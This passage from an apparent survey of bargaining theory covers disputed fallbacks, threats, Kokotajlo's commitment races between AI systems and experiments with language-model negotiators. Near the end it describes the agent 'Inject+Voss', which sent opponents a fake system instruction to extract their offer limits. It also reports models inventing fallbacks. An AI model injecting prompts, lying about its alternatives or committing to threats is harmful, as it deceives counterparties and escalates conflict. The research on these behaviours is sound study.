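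Without a fallback, the agents have to weaken at least one axiom or accept more than one answer. They could give up scale invariance and insist that 0 means the same for both, which would preserve the even split. That assumption is reasonable for money but hard to justify for house rules. They could give up symmetry and let agent 1 always choose, but that would hardly be a compromise. Adding up utilities avoids the contradiction by treating every efficient split as equally good, so it doesn't help them choose.

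Independence is the best candidate, because it is appealing only if the agents' starting point stays the same when options disappear. Conley and colleagues recover close relatives of the standard bargaining solutions by applying the invariance and comparison axioms only to problems with the same reference point. Vartiainen's version of independence also permits 70 and 30 here, because the new law rules out the old reference of (0, 0).

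Without a disagreement point, agents need to agree on another reference point for measuring gains or sacrifices. Gerber conjectures that axioms can't determine one unless they effectively specify it. If Abe and Bea had no disagreement point, Abe could measure gains relative to having no broccoli and ask for half, while Bea could measure sacrifices relative to her ideal and ask for two thirds.

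## What happens when the parties dispute what follows if talks fail?

Suppose two agents are dividing 100 and both accept Nash's rule, which here gives each agent what it would get if talks failed, plus half of what is left. Agent 1 believes that if talks fail, it will get 40 and agent 2 will get nothing, while agent 2 believes the reverse. Each therefore demands 70. The demands add up to 140, so there is no deal.

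Each agent expected 40 if talks failed, so both would have gained from any split that gave each more than 40. They failed to agree because each thought it was owed 70 and held out for it. If each had expected 60 if talks failed, no split could have satisfied both. Two firms in a legal dispute over an asset worth 100 could easily be in that position. If each thinks it is 70 per cent likely to win, and a trial costs each side 10, each expects 60 from a trial and won't settle for less.

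Fallbacks are hard to verify because they are what would happen without a deal. The agents would find out who was right only if talks failed, which is too late to help them bargain. Suppose agent 1 proposes a split of (70, 30) and agent 2 proposes (30, 70). An arbitrator could average the proposals and give each agent 50. But agent 1 could get 55 instead by claiming that the fallbacks were (60, 0) and proposing (80, 20).

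### When only one side knows its fallback

Suppose a seller owns a pump worth *c* to the seller and *v* to a buyer. If talks fail, the seller keeps the pump and the buyer keeps its money. Each knows only its own value, but both know that *c* and *v* are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

In a double auction, both submit a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade halfway between the two. Both have a reason to shade their prices, because a lower bid makes the pump cheaper for the buyer and a higher asking price brings the seller more. In one equilibrium:

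buyer's bid = ⅔*v* + 1/12

seller's asking price = ⅔*c* + ¼

The buyer and seller trade only if *v* − *c* is at least ¼. For example, a seller with a value of 0.3 asks for 0.45, and a buyer with a value of 0.5 bids about 0.42. They don't trade, although both would have gained at any price between 0.3 and 0.5.

If the agents traded the pump whenever the buyer valued it more than the seller did, the average gain would be 1/6, or about 0.167. In this equilibrium, it is 9/64, or about 0.141. About 44 per cent of the worthwhile trades don't happen, but these are the least valuable trades, so the agents lose only 16 per cent of the possible gain.

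Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed this kind of bargaining in 1983. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) notes that they characterised a set of equilibria. In the worst, the buyer always bids 0, the seller always asks for 1, and they never trade.

In the same year, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when both values are private and their ranges overlap, no voluntary procedure can ensure that every worthwhile trade happens unless somebody else puts in money. One way to make both sides honest is to charge the buyer *c* and pay the seller *v*. Neither agent's report affects its own price, so neither gains by lying. But each receives the entire gain from the trade, so an outsider has to cover the difference between the two prices, which averages 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that, with the values in this example,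 no voluntary procedure without outside money can achieve an average gain from trade above 9/64.

The agents could also avoid discussing their fallbacks. If they fix the price at ½ and each accepts or refuses, neither has a reason to lie. The average gain is 1/8, slightly less than the 9/64 from the equilibrium that requires a common prior, but the agents only have to agree on the price.

### When nobody knows the fallback

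Both agents may be unsure what will follow if talks fail. Suppose they agree that the fallbacks (40, 0) and (0, 40) are equally likely. The average fallback is (20, 20), so Nash's rule gives each agent 50. If they wait until they know which one is right, each will get either 70 or 30. That also averages 50, so agents that care only about the average don't mind waiting, but agents that dislike risk would rather settle now.

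Youngsub Chun and William Thomson studied bargaining problems in 1990 in which the set of possible agreements is known and only the fallback is uncertain. Chun (2021), in *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems*, characterises a family of solutions to these problems that includes Nash's and the egalitarian solution.

Agents that agree on how likely each fallback is don't need to know which one would apply. But if each agent thinks the fallback that favours it is 90 per cent likely, agent 1 expects average fallback payoffs of (36, 4) and agent 2 expects (4, 36). Each then demands 66, so talks fail again.

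### When the agents choose the fallback

An agent can also change what will happen if talks fail. In 1953 Nash extended his theory to let each side choose a threat before bargaining begins. Suppose the fallbacks are (30, 30), so each agent would get 50. Agent 1 then commits to sabotage if talks fail, which would lower its own fallback by 10 and agent 2's by 30. The fallbacks become (20, 0), and agent 1 gets 60 under Nash's rule. Agent 1 gains because its threat lowers agent 2's fallback by more than its own.

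If agent 2 can make the same threat, the fallbacks become (−10, −10) and each gets 50 again. The threats don't change the deal, but they make a breakdown much worse for both agents. Threats also work only if the agents are sure to carry them out. Once talks have failed, sabotage only leaves the saboteur 10 worse off, so a threat from an agent that is free to change its mind isn't credible.

Esteban and Sákovics, in *Endogenous bargaining power*, derive the agreement from the conflict that would follow if talks failed. In their example, two siblings divide an inheritance of €10. A court would award them €7 and €3, but their lawyers would cost €5 and €2, leaving them with €2 and €1. Any agreement must therefore give each sibling at least that much.

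Once they have agreed on this, only €7 is left to argue about. If a dispute over the €7 would waste €4 and leave them with another €2 and €1, they can agree on totals of €4 and €2. Repeating this reasoning leads to a final split of about €6.67 and €3.33. Nash's rule would split the €7 equally, for totals of €5.50 and €4.50. Esteban and Sákovics give the stronger sibling more because that sibling's advantage in court affects every step of the negotiation, whereas Nash's rule counts it only once.

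Esteban and Sákovics prove that, under certain conditions, this process leads to a single efficient agreement. One condition is that a small change in what is at stake doesn't cause a large change in the outcome of a dispute. But the siblings have to agree on how every smaller dispute would end, which requires knowing much more than a single fallback. If each sibling thought their own lawyer was the stronger one, each would demand 6.67 of the 10.

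### When the fallback is unjust

The agents may agree on all the facts and still dispute which fallback should count. Suppose agent 2 owns computer chips worth 40, and a joint project that uses them will be worth 100. Both know that agent 1 will seize the chips if talks fail. Agent 1 says the fallbacks are (40, 0), because that is what will happen. Agent 2 says they are (0, 40), because the chips belong to it. They make the same demands as the agents at the start of this section, and no evidence will resolve their dispute.

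Nash's theory supports agent 1, but the philosopher David Gauthier, who tried to derive morality from rational bargaining, would support agent 2. He argued that bargainers must start from a position in which nobody has made others worse off than they would have been without any interaction, except where necessary to avoid becoming worse off themselves. Agent 2 would have its chips if agent 1 didn't exist, so agent 1 can't count them as its own.

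It is hard to explain why agent 1 should accept this if it cares only about its own payoff. Gauthier thought that agents disposed to cooperate would refuse to deal with exploiters. Agent 1 would then lose the joint project by insisting on its threat. But if agent 2 is known to give in when it has no better choice, agent 1 still gains by making the threat. Agent 2 therefore has a reason to commit to refusing before agent 1 makes the threat.

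### Races to commit

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents may rush to make commitments like this, with disastrous results. He is concerned with agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences and ignore how the situation arose. Such agents make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and they usually give in to credible threats themselves, so whoever commits first can control what the other does.

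For example, suppose each agent either insists on 70 or is flexible. The table shows what they get, with agent 1's payoff first.

| | Agent 2 is flexible | Agent 2 insists |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 is flexible | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| Agent 1 insists | 70, 30 | 0, 0 |

This is a version of Chicken, a game named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If agent 1 sees that agent 2 has irrevocably committed to insisting, it will be flexible, because that gets it 30 instead of 0. Agent 2 gains 20 by committing first. But if both commit to insisting before either knows what the other has done, both get 0.

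The outcome depends on the order in which agents learn about each other, which may differ from chronological order. An agent that commits later can still win if the other learns of its commitment before making one of its own. Thinking for longer can be a disadvantage, because an agent that works out what its opponent will do may find that its best response is to give in.

Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. One thinks demanding more than Nash's solution gives is bullying, and the other thinks the same of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. They meet years later and end up at war. Abe and Bea, who were dividing broccoli in the previous section, could have the same problem. If Abe has committed to refusing anything less than the half he gets under Nash's solution, and Bea to refusing anything less than the three fifths she gets under Kalai–Smorodinsky,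 their demands add up to 1.1 servings and neither gets any.

One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and choose wiser commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early could make them decide before they have thought it through. They would all benefit if everyone waited, but each gains by going first. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He replies that AI systems could make binding commitments just by changing their code, and might have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a major problem, but thinks the stakes justify much more work on them.

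### Would more capable agents avoid the race?

Some decision theorists hope that updateless agents could stay out of the race to commit first. An updateless agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it learned particular facts, so it doesn't need to bind itself in advance. If it later thinks of a better way to divide things, it can check whether its earlier self would have wanted to use that method. This should prevent commitments that are merely hasty.

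Learning the other agent's demand doesn't remove an agent's reason to insist on its own, according to *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). An updateless agent may have planned not to let the other's demand influence its own, because otherwise the other could exploit it. If both agents plan this way, they are in effect choosing their demands at the same time.

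In the table above, insisting gives an agent a higher average payoff than being flexible if it thinks the other agent is less than 40 per cent likely to insist. Two agents that each put that chance at 20 per cent expect 56 from insisting and 46 from being flexible, so both insist and get 0. Each chose sensibly given its beliefs, and greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily have changed either one's beliefs about an agent it had never met.

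Another proposal is for an agent to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones often enough that the other agent gains nothing by making them. If 50 is fair and the other agent demands 70, the first agent can accept 70 per cent of the time. The other agent then averages 49, so it would have done better to ask for 50. This can limit the damage even when the agents disagree about what is fair. Bea thinks Abe should get two fifths. If Abe insists on half, she can accept slightly less than 80 per cent of the time, so that he averages just under two fifths.

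But Abe may not respond to Bea's policy. He may have already committed himself, expecting most people to give in. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* argues that the proposal solves the whole problem only if nearly every agent adopts it. Capable agents might all find the same method if one were best, but the best way to bargain depends on whom an agent expects to meet. Agents that have dealt with different opponents may therefore disagree about which method is best.

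Agents may also need to bargain before they become extremely capable, and a more capable agent may face a more capable opponent. For example, improving a Go program can make it easier for the program to beat people, but not to beat an equally improved copy of itself.

These arguments don't imply that conflict is likely. According to the same essay, fair demands will probably be more common than aggressive ones because a wider range of agents will accept them. It also argues that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, though this isn't certain.

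### Remedies and what they take for granted

The agents could look for a focal point, an agreement that stands out to both of them. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* suggests that Nash's solution might be one, because plausible axioms support it. But the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has its own axioms, and Nash's solution still needs a disagreement point. An even split is simpler, but agents that share a task may have to decide whether to split the hours or the income equally. To use a focal point, the agents therefore need to describe the problem the same way and have some confidence that the same option stands out to the other.

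Yudkowsky has proposed a procedure for agents that disagree about fairness. Each agent starts from the division it considers fair, then accepts progressively worse outcomes for itself, provided the other agent also ends up slightly worse off than under that division. Suppose agent 1 thinks (60, 40) is fair and will give up 10 of its own payoff for every 1 that agent 2 loses. It will accept (60, 40), then (50, 39), then (40, 38), and so on. Agent 2 starts from (40, 60) and follows the same procedure with the roles reversed.

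The two lists meet when each gets about 38. This wastes 24 of the 100 but is better than nothing. If agent 2 had started from (30, 70) instead, it would have ended with about 37 and agent 1 with 27, so the more aggressive claim would have left both worse off.

However, an agent may refuse to join a procedure that prevents fights. Suppose agent 2 expects agent 1 to back down out of fear of a fight. If agent 2 joins, agent 1 may have less to fear and demand more. Agent 1 could promise not to, but to verify that promise, agent 2 would have to know what agent 1 would have demanded without the procedure, which nobody can observe once the procedure is in place.

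Safe Pareto improvements, proposed by Oesterheld and Conitzer, face a similar difficulty. They are changes to the game meant to leave nobody worse off, and possibly somebody better off, whatever the agents would have done by default. Suppose that if two agents both insist on 70, they fight and each ends up with −20. Their owners could instruct them to bargain exactly as they otherwise would, but to walk away with 0 instead of fighting. The owners don't need to agree on how likely a fight is or what division would be fair.

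The remedy works only if the agents keep bargaining as though failed talks would still lead to a fight. An agent that thinks the other is 35 per cent likely to insist should be flexible if it would lose 20 in a fight, but should insist if it can walk away instead. If both agents adjust like this, removing the fight will lead to more breakdowns. The reference they need is therefore how they would bargain by default, with the fight still possible. Esteban and Sákovics point out that countries at war sometimes accept limits of this kind, such as not bombing civilian targets.

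Agents that meet repeatedly may be able to do without an agreed fallback. One proposal, infra-Bayesian haggling, comes from a theory of learning for agents that can't assign a precise probability to everything that might happen. Each agent starts with an optimistic hypothesis about how the other will behave and acts on it until the other's behaviour contradicts it. The agent then drops that hypothesis and usually tries a less ambitious one.

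In the simplest case, both agents start by expecting 100 and gradually lower their demands. If they lower them at the same speed, each gets 50. If agent 1 lowers its demands twice as fast, it gets 33 and agent 2 gets 67. The agents don't need a common prior, but their starting hypotheses affect who gets more.

The argument for this proposal is still informal. It also assumes that agents can see each other's actions and recover from their mistakes, so it wouldn't help with a single negotiation or a war. With three players, the demands can settle on an outcome that is worse for everyone than another available outcome.

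### How language models negotiate

Experiments with language models have mostly tested simpler negotiations, in which each agent knows its own limits but not the other's. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest, an online competition held in February 2025. Participants wrote prompts for agents that negotiated with one another over a rental contract, a job offer and the price of a chair. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that the competition involved 286 prompt writers and 182,812 negotiations.

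Agents with warmer styles did better on average, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming value for themselves. One participant told an agent called "The Art of the Deal" to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that other agents often walked away from this agent, so it had trouble claiming any value. "Therapist 2.0" was prompted to build rapport and get everything it could out of the deal, and it did well at both reaching deals and claiming value.

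These are correlations, so warmth may not have caused all of the difference, and all the negotiations were one-off. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, the study's co-author Jared Curhan says warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to put up with rude treatment.

Some agents failed to keep their limits private. An agent called "Inject+Voss" sent its opponents a message that looked like a system instruction, asking them to list their opening, middle and final offers. It assured them that it wouldn't see the answers. When an opponent later proposed worse terms than it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked how it was supposed to accept them. Inject+Voss was one of the best agents at claiming value, but ranked in the bottom 12 per cent for opponent satisfaction. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem assumes that agents keep their values private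 unless they gain by revealing them, which the opponents that answered the message failed to do.

Other models revealed their limits without being tricked. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared four language models with people in negotiations where the seller's minimum was $225,000 and the midpoint of the possible range was $230,000. Three of the models, when selling, often revealed their minimum early, against their instructions. People opened near the midpoint and settled there, while all the model buyers opened at $225,000. The study treats that opening offer as a failure to judge the room for bargaining, although it was also the lowest price the seller could accept.

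Agents can also lie about their fallbacks. In the same study, o4-mini invented a fallback 7 per cent of the time, GPT-4.1-nano 5 per cent and people 3 per cent. The models also tended towards fixed prices regardless of which side had more bargaining power. Under Nash's rule, the price should have moved in favour of the side with the better fallback.

In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), the average price was lower when the buyer made the first offer than when the seller did. When people bargain, their opening offers also predict the final price. Nash's formula doesn't include the opening offer, so agents that respond to it may be using it as a reference instead of their fallbacks. Smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini sometimes reversed their concessions, as when a buyer followed one offer with a lower one.

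Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between nine newer models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller negotiated over quantity and total payment, and delay reduced the value of any deal. The only private information was the buyer's knowledge of how much demand to expect. The prompts gave both sides the payoff formulas, the possible levels of demand and their odds, and each side's patience, so the agents had a common prior and a clear fallback.

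The agents reached a deal 98.9 per cent of the time and, ignoring delay, earned 95.4 per cent of the most they could have earned together. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. They lost 21 to 34 per cent of the possible total to this delay, depending on the level of patience specified in their prompts.

Agents that knew the fallback didn't always use it. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, although walking away would have cost that side nothing. The rate was 0.6 per cent for the middle group and zero for the strongest. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the strongest models earned 98.9 per cent of the possible total before allowing for delay, compared with 91.0 per cent for the weakest. *LLM Rationalis?* concluded that better models don't negotiate better, but it tested older and mostly small models.

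How buyers and sellers split the gains depended partly on which company made the model. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, buyers got an average of 40 per cent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen's strongest model was capable, but as a seller against other companies' models it kept only 27 per cent, so capability alone didn't determine how it fared.

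The patience stated in the prompts had a much larger effect on the division, accounting for 90 per cent of the variation that Liang and Xu could explain. Since a firm writes its agent's prompt, it can make the agent act more patient than the firm is. This is a mild form of the commitments that worry Kokotajlo. Liang and Xu found that the best patience setting depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling.
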